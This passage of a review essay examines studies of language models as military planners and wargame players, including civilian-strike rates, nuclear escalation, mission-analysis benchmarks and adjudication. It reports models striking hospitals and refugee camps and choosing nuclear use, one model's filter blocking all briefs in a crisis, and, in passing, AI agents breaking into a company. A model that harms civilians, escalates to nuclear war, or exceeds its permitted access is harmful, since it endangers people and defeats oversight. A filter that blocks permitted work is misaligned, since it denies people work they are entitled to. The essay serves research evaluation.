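| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Mean harm per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean harm per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilians, and Llama did so most often. Llama and Gemini were the only pair with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. Llama also had higher mean and maximum harm scores than GPT-4o. The models' dual-use rates were too close to tell apart.

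The civilian strikes came in clusters. Gemini's rate of 0.90 per run means 27 strikes in 30 runs, all in five of those runs. By the same calculation, Llama averaged about five civilian strikes in each affected run and GPT-4o four or five. The models therefore differed much more in how often attacks on civilians began than in how many followed. The strikes may have clustered because the prompts include the history of the war, so all six players read about a strike on a hospital on later turns.

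The models mostly avoided civilian targets. The six nations could take 252 actions in a run, and players choosing all of them at random from the 29 options other than messages would strike civilians about 43 times. But a commander who deliberately struck even one hospital would commit a grave violation.

The region had no clear effect on civilian strikes, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini ordered 82% more of them in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, and Llama ordered 48% more in Eastern Europe. Since the nations were invented, these results are weak evidence of how a model would treat real countries.

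Every model struck civilians more often as the war went on. Across all three, the share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5% at the start to 25.3% at the end. Drinkall concludes that planning over many turns could carry serious risks. However, the prompt also included the current day of the 14-day game, so the models may have been responding to the approaching end, as GPT-5.2 may have done in Payne's tournament.

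### What the targeting scores measure

The list of actions identifies exactly what each strike would hit. The entry for attacking a refugee camp, for example, lists "extensive civilian harm" as an effect. This makes the civilian strikes more troubling, because they can't be explained by mistaking a camp for a military target.

A perfect score would be much less reassuring, because the hard part of real targeting is often working out what an object is from a blurred image, an intercepted call or an old map. A model that never attacks anything labelled "hospital" may still recommend bombing a hospital that another system has mislabelled "command post".

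Drinkall treats the harm figures as useful only for comparing models. They derive from the US military's practice of estimating civilian deaths before a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an estimate of 30 deaths reportedly meant that the Secretary of Defense or the president had to decide. Drinkall based the estimate for each target on the three deadliest recent attacks of its kind in a conflict database, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical strike. The hospital figure of 210 depends heavily on one event with 471 deaths, and the median death toll of the three is 100. The estimate for a refugee camp is 86 in the main text and 64 in the appendix.

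Mean harm can fall as a model kills more people. A model that strikes one hospital has a mean harm of 210. If it then destroys nine bridges, the total rises to 255 deaths but the mean falls to 25.5.

None of the four measures captures proportionality, which requires weighing the harm against the military advantage, because Drinkall assigned no value to the advantage. Five expected deaths might be acceptable for a bridge that an armoured division is about to cross and excessive for one that carries only farm traffic, but both bridges would get the same score.

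Drinkall also acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged violence, since half of the actions it offered were strikes. The test League and Dawson propose, which compares menus with free choice, would also help to check this.

### Legal choices with missing or contradictory information

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to reproducing the uncertainty of a real headquarters. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, disguised the names and asked nine models what to do. The scenarios include human shields, heritage sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario.

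Li and colleagues score how many of the applicable legal limits a model mentions and, separately, how often its recommendations comply with the law. Compliance ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware near the front.

They also removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, or added reports that contradicted each other. Performance fell sharply as they removed more information. Compressing the models to fit smaller devices also lowered performance. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced violations. A military that picks a small model for speed, compresses it and skips the reasoning may therefore remove several safeguards at once.

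Li and colleagues conclude that current models are not ready to act on their own in combat. The evidence is good enough to reject the weakest models for this use, but less useful for approving the strongest, because even in the degraded scenarios someone has already put the sensor data into words.

### COA-GPT and the StarCraft II battles

A battle plan includes where and when each unit moves, as well as which targets to attack. The US Army Research Laboratory tried an early language-model planner in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that researchers had modified to represent tanks, infantry and helicopters. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans.

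The study used one scenario, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model received extracts from military doctrine and the exact position of every unit on both sides. It then gave each friendly unit one order, either to move to a point and fight any enemies on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The orders stayed fixed for the whole battle.

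Goecks and Waytowich compared the plans with the published results of reinforcement-learning agents for the same scenario. The best agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, using a series of lessons built from one human demonstration. Goecks and Waytowich also had a human expert play the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

Without human help, the text-only planner outscored all the learned agents on average. After people corrected its plans, its best version scored 3.4% below the human's mean. But the planner lost more friendly units than the other systems, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. Goecks and Waytowich suggest the planner's fixed orders caused its higher losses, since every other player could adjust during the battle.

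The scoring also penalized losses lightly. A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed the river and for each enemy destroyed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated across a bridge or was destroyed. A plan that got every unit across and destroyed every enemy but lost 15 of its 16 units would score 180 out of a possible 330. The listed rules gave no points for seizing the objective, the purpose of the mission.

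The 50 simulations of each version came from only five plans, each played ten times. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the repeats added little information. Humans also supplied a good part of the plan when they corrected the model, telling it to send both helicopter units against the enemy's aircraft and to split most of the other units between the two enemy artillery positions.

The enemy stayed in fixed positions or flew a set patrol, so the study showed that a 2024 model could turn a map and a complete list of units into orders that worked against a predictable opponent. The model wrote a plan in seconds without training for the scenario, which was a real advance over the learned agents. Future work would have to show whether the same system could plan for other terrain.

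### The Air Force's DASH experiments

More recent experiments have used AI tools alongside serving military staff, including the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. The tools may not be language models, and the Air Force has not named the companies involved in the most widely reported event.

In the 2025 DASH-2 experiment, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is roughly 400 times as fast. But Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said that not all of the AI plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

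The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the press release's enthusiasm with Claude's caution. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained many errors.

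Speed creates a new difficulty if people must check the plans. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who needed one minute per plan would take five hours to check all the plans for one problem.

At DASH-3, held in Las Vegas that September, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were "viable and tactically valid". The AI tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

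The Air Force itself judged the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account reports how many plans the Air Force judged, what made a plan viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. An independent panel could not repeat the assessment from what the Air Force has published.

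The comparison is also between the best tool and the human average. If all seven tools produced workable plans 90% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the luckiest tool would most likely score 29 out of 30, or 97%. Such luck could not explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the other tools' scores would give a fairer picture of what a headquarters could expect.

The human planners faced other difficulties in the test. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems that spanned several types of warfare. Most had worked only on air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks. The company behind the best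 tool had cleaned up all the data and converted the text into a form its software could use.

The result is still useful, because real staffs face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and software does not lose track of details in a long briefing. It supports using the tool to suggest plans when the data is clean and time is short. It does not show that the tool would beat experienced planners at their usual work, or that its plans would work against an enemy who reacts. Human organisers had to add the weather by hand, which matters because weather caused one of the errors in DASH-2.

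One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a two-week event that combined several AI tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again showed faster decisions and that the analysis was continuing. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on a later DASH experiment, which used a joint Air Force and Space Force crew and collected data on their workload. The 2025 figures remain the best public evidence on the share of plans that would work.

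### Working out what the problem is

Before anyone proposes a plan, a military staff must work out what its orders require, what it may not do and what it does not yet know. This step is called mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on it, including several of the strongest now available. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge, though their results are unfavourable to the technology.

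Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Military planners had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for ten such crises. In one crisis, the United States is protecting civilians in Cuba while preparing, on paper only, for regime change. A good brief has to recognise that the two must stay separate, because mixing them would make the protection look like a pretext for invasion.

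Muse Spark 1.3, the best model, got 62% of the requirements right. Across the models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for points that a single document stated outright, 49% for points that combined several facts and 33% for judgements that no document contained. The models were much better at listing constraints (72%) than at identifying what a commander would need to know before making later decisions (31%).

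About 60% of the failures were omissions, which a busy officer may find harder to notice than a false statement. Every model's briefs averaged between three and five of the mistakes the planners had listed, and about two of these were critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but came fifth for coverage, so the best choice of model depends partly on which kind of failure a headquarters can catch. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief in one crisis and four out of five in another.

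The length limit may account for some of the omissions. With about 126 requirements per crisis, a brief has roughly 24 words for each, although requirements to avoid a mistake need no words. Without the limit, scores correlated much more strongly with length. But the models were weakest at the same steps even in briefs below the limit, so lack of space cannot fully explain the omissions.

An AI judge graded the briefs. On a sample of 190 verdicts, it agreed with the majority of four human planners slightly more often than the planners agreed with each other. The benchmark's requirements are published, unlike those of DASH-3. However, it includes no briefs by human staff, so it doesn't show whether a trained officer with the same documents and the same 3,000 words would score 50% or 90%.

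## AI players compared with human players

Like the mission-analysis test, the crisis games lack a human baseline, because no people played them. By Payne's definition, models resorted to nuclear weapons in 20 of his 21 games. If human experts had done the same under his rules, the likely explanation would be the rules, which give territory to whoever escalates further. If people had done so in only 3 games, the models would be the more likely explanation. Having people play the same game is the most direct way to tell whether the rules or the models explain the result.

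### The Taiwan Strait experiment

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest comparison so far. Its game is set in 2026, when a US carrier strike group meets a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. Players act as advisers on the US National Security Council. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

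In the first move, the players recommend when the ships may fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second move, the president uses the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players have to plan what to do next. The two moves offer 21 actions in total, from diplomacy to invasion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) points out that none is nuclear.

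Lamparth and colleagues varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction, which made eight variants of the game. The human players came from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. The conference version of the study had 107 human players in 21 teams, and a later version had 214 in 48 teams.

A single language model played each AI team. It received descriptions of six players, based on the human players' survey answers. In the main comparison, it wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words for each move and then chose the team's actions. Each model played 80 games, ten in each version. People and models never played against each other.

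The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, in the later version, GPT-4o. All three are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tests frontier models, but it still cites Lamparth and colleagues for a comparison with human experts.

### Where the models and the experts agreed

Lamparth and colleagues counted a model as matching the experts on an action if they found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose it. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, matched on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These results give no reason to expect newer models to play more like people.

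Human and simulated teams can also differ considerably on an action that counts as a match. If about half the teams choose an action, a comparison of 48 human teams with 80 simulated ones will usually miss a gap of less than about 18 percentage points. Adding human teams should make real differences easier to find, but the number of matches rose between the two versions of the study, from 13 to 16 for GPT-3.5 and from 8 to 10 for GPT-4, so some of the differences in the conference version were probably due to chance.

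In both versions of the paper, China's reaction affected the choices of human and simulated teams. The other two conditions had less consistent effects. In the conference version, the weapon's accuracy affected both models and the crew's training affected neither. In the later version, accuracy affected no model and training affected only GPT-3.5.

In the first move, all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more than the experts did, but only to select targets, with a person deciding whether to fire. In the second move, all three models favoured increasing defence production more than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves, GPT-4 favoured gathering intelligence at home, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

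Payne cites the study by Lamparth and colleagues as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than people. The researchers themselves write only that the models "can be more aggressive", and they report no clear pattern in the second move.

Lamparth and colleagues' measure of aggressiveness is also rough. They count a team's aggressive actions and subtract its de-escalatory ones, but 12 of the 14 options in the second move count as aggressive, including defending, deterring and gathering foreign intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. A team that defends its ships, gathers intelligence and opens talks would have a net aggressive score. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players.

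By this classification, human teams that were de-escalatory in the first move turned aggressive in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The margin of error on the human figure runs from 50% to 78%, so GPT-4 may not have differed from people.

The models' choices also depended on whether they wrote a discussion before acting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts without a discussion and closer to them with one, while GPT-4o with a discussion tended to be more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues chose the length of discussion for the main comparison after seeing these results, so some of the resemblance to people may come from that choice.

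GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100 when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Protecting American lives ranked higher, and that may be why the model fired more often.

### Pacifists who played like sociopaths

Lamparth and colleagues found that changing the mix of ages, genders and careers in a simulated team made no significant difference to any action. They still found no significant difference, with any of the models, when they described every player on a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

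The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". It may be one reason why it hardly mattered who the players were.

Hawkish prompts did make war more likely in the Azuristan game, but those prompts told each leader how to behave, and each leader spoke for itself. In the Taiwan game, the prompts only described the players, and one model spoke for all six. A model may follow instructions about how to behave but ignore descriptions of what a player is like.

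A model that plays a cautious cabinet and a reckless one the same way has a serious weakness as a stand-in for human players. A government cannot use it to find out how the two cabinets would handle the same crisis.

### A game in which the humans were the aggressive ones

In a smaller experiment, people were more aggressive than GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that George Mason University held in December 2023, using another Taiwan crisis adapted from a Stanford scenario. A committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 each faced a Chinese team played by American staff.

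The human players threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly proposed high-level diplomacy and defensive measures. China backed down against the human players, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for invading Taiwan.

Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack. It may have, but each committee played only once, and the Chinese team overheard some of the human committee's discussions. Even if the caution did invite the attack, GPT-4 would still have received a better escalation score for it.

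### Human players and nuclear weapons

The best evidence on how people behave with nuclear options is a game that 580 people played in 115 teams. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer designed it to test how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect a crisis (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

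No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Players mostly explained their restraint in simple terms, such as wanting to avoid nuclear war at all costs. However, 81% of teams in the second scenario put their nuclear forces on alert. Some teams that feared a cyberattack on their command system gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or automated the launch.

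The treatment had a large effect on nuclear use in the second scenario. Among teams with a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, 21% used nuclear weapons when their own command was not vulnerable to such an attack, and 11% did when it was. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons.

It is tempting to set the 9% beside Payne's 95% and conclude that models are ten times as willing to use nuclear weapons as people. But the two games differ in nearly everything that could affect the rate:

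| | Human game | Payne's game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Team of four to six people | One language model |
| Opponent | None | Another language model |
| Decisions | One plan per scenario | Up to 40 turns |
| Result of a move | None, since nobody adjudicates | Territory for the higher rung |
| Counts as nuclear use | A nuclear attack | Any move at 450 or above, including some threats |
| Unit counted | One team | A game in which either side did it |

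The number of decisions alone could produce most of the gap. Suppose each player has a 9% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, independently of what happened before. In a game with two players and 15 turns, the chance that neither ever uses them is 0.91 to the power of 30, or about 6%, so at least one player would use them in about 94% of games, almost exactly Payne's figure. Real people would not behave like this, because a team that has refused to use nuclear weapons once will probably refuse again. But the calculation shows that a low rate per decision can produce a high rate per game.

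The players' role matters too. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a US–China wargame with nuclear options that experts played 15 times. They acted as operational commanders, who could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. A rate from that game would show how often commanders request nuclear weapons, but a president might refuse those requests.

In the RUSI commentary, Leo Keay compares his AI simulations with human tabletop exercises. He reports that both point to nuclear use when a country is about to lose a war, before its survival is at stake. However, he had given the model material that included insights from wargames, so it may have learned the pattern from people.

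Even a perfect human baseline would only show how people behave in games. League and Dawson note that wargame players have an unrealistically strong bias towards action. There is also no agreed real-world rate to compare results with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

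### What AI-only games are about

Without a baseline from real wars, researchers disagree about what they can learn from games played only by machines. Panda and Reddie say that treating such games as wargames is a category error, because a wargame is a method for studying human judgement under pressure, while games between language models provide data on the models. In their view, much of a wargame's value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players explain why they acted as they did.

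League and Dawson agree with that last point but think machine decision-making is a proper subject for a wargame. They would widen the definition from human cognition to "decision-maker cognition", because they expect mixed teams of people and AI systems to make many future decisions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider describes a definition of wargames she published with two colleagues. It requires human players, so Payne's tournament would not count as a wargame.

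This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology. Panda and Reddie accept that researchers can learn about models from AI-only games, and League and Dawson accept that researchers can learn much less from these games about how people would fight.

Payne and Cohen disagree more substantially about whether a model could ever stand in for people. Payne thinks AI simulation can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would be enough, because people are too strange. Human players forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and prefer some colleagues to others, and she argues that these quirks help a game resemble a real conflict.

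League and Dawson list some of the same quirks as a problem, because no experimenter can fully control a player's background or state of mind on the day. Which view is right depends on what the researcher is studying. A researcher wants grudges to average out when testing how a new weapon changes decisions, but they may be the most important factor in how a particular cabinet might blunder into war.

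Payne's condition is also hard to meet, because researchers can check a model against people only in games that people have played, and must then trust it in games they have not played. In the Taiwan study, GPT-3.5 chose most actions about as often as the experts did, but the pacifists and sociopaths it simulated played alike. Matching the experts' averages therefore did not mean it could predict what a different group of people would do.

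A better test would be whether a model reproduces the reasons for a difference. Researchers could give current models the briefing from Schneider and colleagues' game and see whether nuclear use rises when the team has a cyber weapon and disappears when it doesn't. They would have to change the story or use unpublished results, because the paper may be in the models' training data.

The remaining disagreement is about what role AI will have in strategic decisions. Cohen accepts that AI players would make more sense if governments meant to hand these decisions to language models, but she does not expect this. League and Dawson do not expect it soon either, but they think AI advice will influence what people decide. If so, the model's behaviour matters even when a person makes the final decision, and the next step is to measure how much the advice influences that decision.

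### People deciding with AI advice

Several military exercises have included both people and AI systems. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, held in November 2025 to test whether human–AI teaming was viable. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), players from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI, so the exercise tested the AI as an opponent rather than an adviser.

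In the US Air Force's first DASH experiment, digital aids let people deal with twice as many problems and produce three times as many valid solutions, according to official figures in Breaking Defense. That is 50% more valid solutions per problem. These figures measure output and do not show whether anyone abandoned a plan because of the software.

Jaffer and Jones address that question more directly. GPT-4 suggested measures that the human committee had not considered, such as evacuation plans and a campaign to win public support. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such suggestions and often adopted them. But their answers were hypothetical, and GPT-4 ignored some of the questions it received.

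People who get advice from a system can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is relying on the system too much, for example by following it when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the system when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, whose combat system correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

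Kahn and colleagues measured both mistakes in 236 US Army cadets at West Point and in 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The prompt described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Half the advice was wrong.

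When given advice, the cadets changed their answer on 14% of tasks and the public on 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

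Part of the gap may simply reflect that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to take advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

Explaining more about how the software reached its answer may help. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which such explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that simplistic or demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Reducing aversion helps only if the advice is good. Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments with US Army staff officers found language models unreliable at calculation, spatial reasoning and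 long-term memory.

Identifying an aircraft is a long way from deciding whether to start a war, but the design of Kahn and colleagues' experiment would work for both. The important quantity is how often people give way when the adviser disagrees with them. If people alone would order a strike in a share *h* of crises, the adviser recommends one in a share *a*, and people give way in a share *s* of disagreements, then the share of crises that end in a strike is

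*h* + *s*(*a* − *h*)

Half the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, so it contradicted about half of the cadets' first answers. If cadets switched only when contradicted, they switched in about 28% of disagreements. If officers in a crisis switched at the same rate, and would order a strike 10% of the time on their own, a model that recommended a strike 60% of the time would more than double their strike rate, to 10 + 0.28 × 50 = 24%. This would happen even though the officers rejected the model's advice in most disagreements.

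Games with only human players measure *h* and games with only models measure *a*, but neither measures *s*. A crisis game could measure *s* by having each team write a plan, read the model's recommendation and revise the plan if it wishes. Some randomly chosen teams could receive advice from a deliberately aggressive model, to see how many notice.

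## How referees, scoring and sample size shape the findings

A crisis game that goes beyond one move needs a referee to decide what each plan achieved before the players make the next one. Researchers then score the moves and count the games. All of this affects the result, so a finding that a model escalates applies to that model with a particular referee, menu of moves, scoring scale and goal.

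### Rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication

The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (2013) describes three ways to referee a game. In rigid adjudication, the referee applies fixed rules, as in chess. In free adjudication, the referee uses professional judgement, like the judge of an art show. Semi-rigid adjudication combines the two, usually by letting the referee adjust or overrule the results the rules produce.

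Rigid rules leave less room for a referee's bias, but they can't cover a move that nobody foresaw. The College often uses free adjudication for games about campaigns and strategy, which depend more on expert judgement. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* points out that rigid rules also let board and computer games run without a referee.

AI studies use both extremes. Payne's nuclear tournament used rigid adjudication, and the language-model referee in Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe used free adjudication.

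### Why the referee may be the dominant player

*Adjudication*, a conference talk by Naval War College professor Downes-Martin (2011), argues that referees of strategic games have more influence than anyone else in the room. In a tank battle, a referee can rely on ballistics and on records of many earlier engagements. Nobody has fought an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so the referee has no such records and must decide what could happen, which of those things did happen, and what to tell each team about it.

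But the referee knows no more about such a war than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why the referee's expert advisers, if they do know more, are not playing instead. He concludes that such games produce results that are "seductively compelling but ultimately unreliable". In a later article with the same title, *Adjudication* (2013), he limits the argument to games that explore unfamiliar problems, excluding those that teach officers about well-understood ones.

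He proposes two remedies. One is to record and analyse the referee's decisions just like the players'. The other is to pay less attention to what players chose and more to why, for example by comparing the message a player meant to send with the one the opponent received. A nuclear wargame at the College in 2009 used the second but not the first.

His argument draws on psychological research into overconfidence and does not compare the rulings of different referees, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect. Fixed rules do not solve the problem, because whoever writes them makes the referee's decisions in advance. When Payne wrote that the side on the higher rung gains territory, he decided how nuclear crises work, and there is very little historical evidence on whether he was right.

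### Running the same referee twice

Unlike a human referee, a language model can rule on the same move twice without remembering its first ruling, which makes its consistency easy to measure. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October 2026 preprint, measured this with 378 actions from nine games. The exercise was about an AI incident, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, not combat. The players' actions came from a fixed script.

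Each action came with a claim about its chance of success and a list of points for and against it. The referee set a target number, then added a bonus or penalty to the roll of a 20-sided die. Under the rigid rules, a claimed chance of *p*% gave a target of

(100 − *p*) / 5 + 1

rounded to a whole number, and the bonus was the number of points in favour minus the number against, up to 3 either way. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance, so the target was 9. The roll was 10 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded with 12. When the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set the target at 12 with no bonus, and the same roll of 10 failed.

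Epstein kept every die roll the same, so only the referee could change an outcome. He then ran each AI judge again on the same actions. The table shows the share of outcomes that changed.

| AI judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge with the other changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than the judges' own inconsistency would, and nine games are too few to confirm even that small difference. The method affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

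The rigid rules and a panel of four AI judges gave different outcomes for 40 of the 378 actions, but the total number of successes hid most of these changes. The total rose only from 271 under the rules to 279 under the panel, because the panel changed 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures.

Some of the exercise's conclusions were much more fragile than others. The conclusion that new AI agents would resume the work of earlier ones depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rigid rules and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. The conclusion that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every method, and only one rerun reduced the count to eight.

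These figures measure stability, not correctness. The rigid rules are perfectly stable, but they rely on players' own estimates of their chances. A player who claims a 90% chance gets a target of 3, while one who claims 30% for the same action gets a target of 15, so a live player would soon learn to exaggerate. No human referee ruled on the same actions, so Epstein cannot show which method was closest to expert judgement.

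The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Epstein acknowledges that he founded the consultancy that designed the exercise and could profit from wider use of these methods. He also reran the judges six weeks later without specifying the exact model versions, so model updates may have caused some of the changes between the two runs.

The effect could be larger in a live crisis game, because each ruling shapes the moves that follow. Suppose a game has ten refereed moves and a free judge would reverse each ruling 15% of the time, independently of the others. Two runs of the judge would agree on all ten rulings about 20% of the time. With a reversal rate of 4%, they would agree on all ten about 66% of the time. Two games may therefore differ only because the judge ruled differently.

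### How a menu changes behaviour

Suppose a menu has ten options, one of which is a nuclear attack. A player who picks at random will choose it 10% of the time. If the designer splits the nuclear attack into a demonstration blast, a strike on troops and a strike on a city, the menu has 12 options and the same player will use nuclear weapons 25% of the time.

A random player is a useful baseline even though language models do not pick at random, and Drinkall's air wars used one. The menu of actions can also make a player look more restrained than it is. For example, the Taiwan game of Lamparth and colleagues had no nuclear option, so it could not show whether any player would have used one.

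### How two reasonable scales can disagree

In a hypothetical ten-turn crisis, Leader A raids the border every turn, while Leader B holds peace talks for nine turns and launches a nuclear strike on the tenth. One researcher uses an evenly spaced escalation scale, scoring talks as 0, a border raid as 3 and a nuclear strike as 5. Another scores the same acts by the harm they do, as 0, 5 and 100.

| | Evenly spaced scale | Scale weighted by harm |
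|---|---|---|
| Leader A: ten border raids | 30 | 50 |
| Leader B: nine rounds of talks, one nuclear strike | 5 | 100 |

Leader A is six times as escalatory on the first scale and half as escalatory on the second. Both scales put the acts in the same order, so neither is obviously wrong. But they space the acts differently, and any total or average depends on that spacing.

Which model looks more dangerous can depend on the measure. In Payne's tournament, Claude reached tactical nuclear use in more of its games than GPT-5.2 (86% against 64%), but full nuclear war in fewer (0% against 14%). If accidents are excluded, both models' rates of full nuclear war are zero.

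The result can also depend on which day the researcher measures escalation. Rivera and colleagues give average escalation scores for the first, eighth and last days of their 14-day, eight-nation game. With no crisis at the start, GPT-4's score more than doubled from 4.85 to 10.80 by day 8, then fell to 5.75 (±3.26) by day 14, so comparing only the first and last days would show almost no change. GPT-3.5 escalated much more clearly, rising from 10.15 on the first day to 26.02 on the last.

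Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing how often each player chose each action. Readers can then calculate their own scores, whether they think a nuclear strike should count as much as 20 border raids or 2,000.

### What an assigned objective measures

If the rules reward the more aggressive side and the prompt instructs a model to win, escalation may show only that the model can apply the rules and follow instructions. A more capable model might work out sooner that aggression helps it win, and get a worse escalation score as a result.

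League and Dawson's experiments point to the same problem, since nuclear war broke out only after Red received an explicit goal. Researchers could test for this by keeping the story and reversing the reward, so that the side that shows restraint gains territory. A model that then becomes peaceful was probably following the incentive, but one that keeps escalating has a habit that the rules don't explain, which would be far better evidence about the model itself.

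### How much 21 games can show

Payne's best-known figure comes from 20 of 21 games, or 95%. To see how far chance could have affected it, one can calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The simplest formula gives 86% to 104%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

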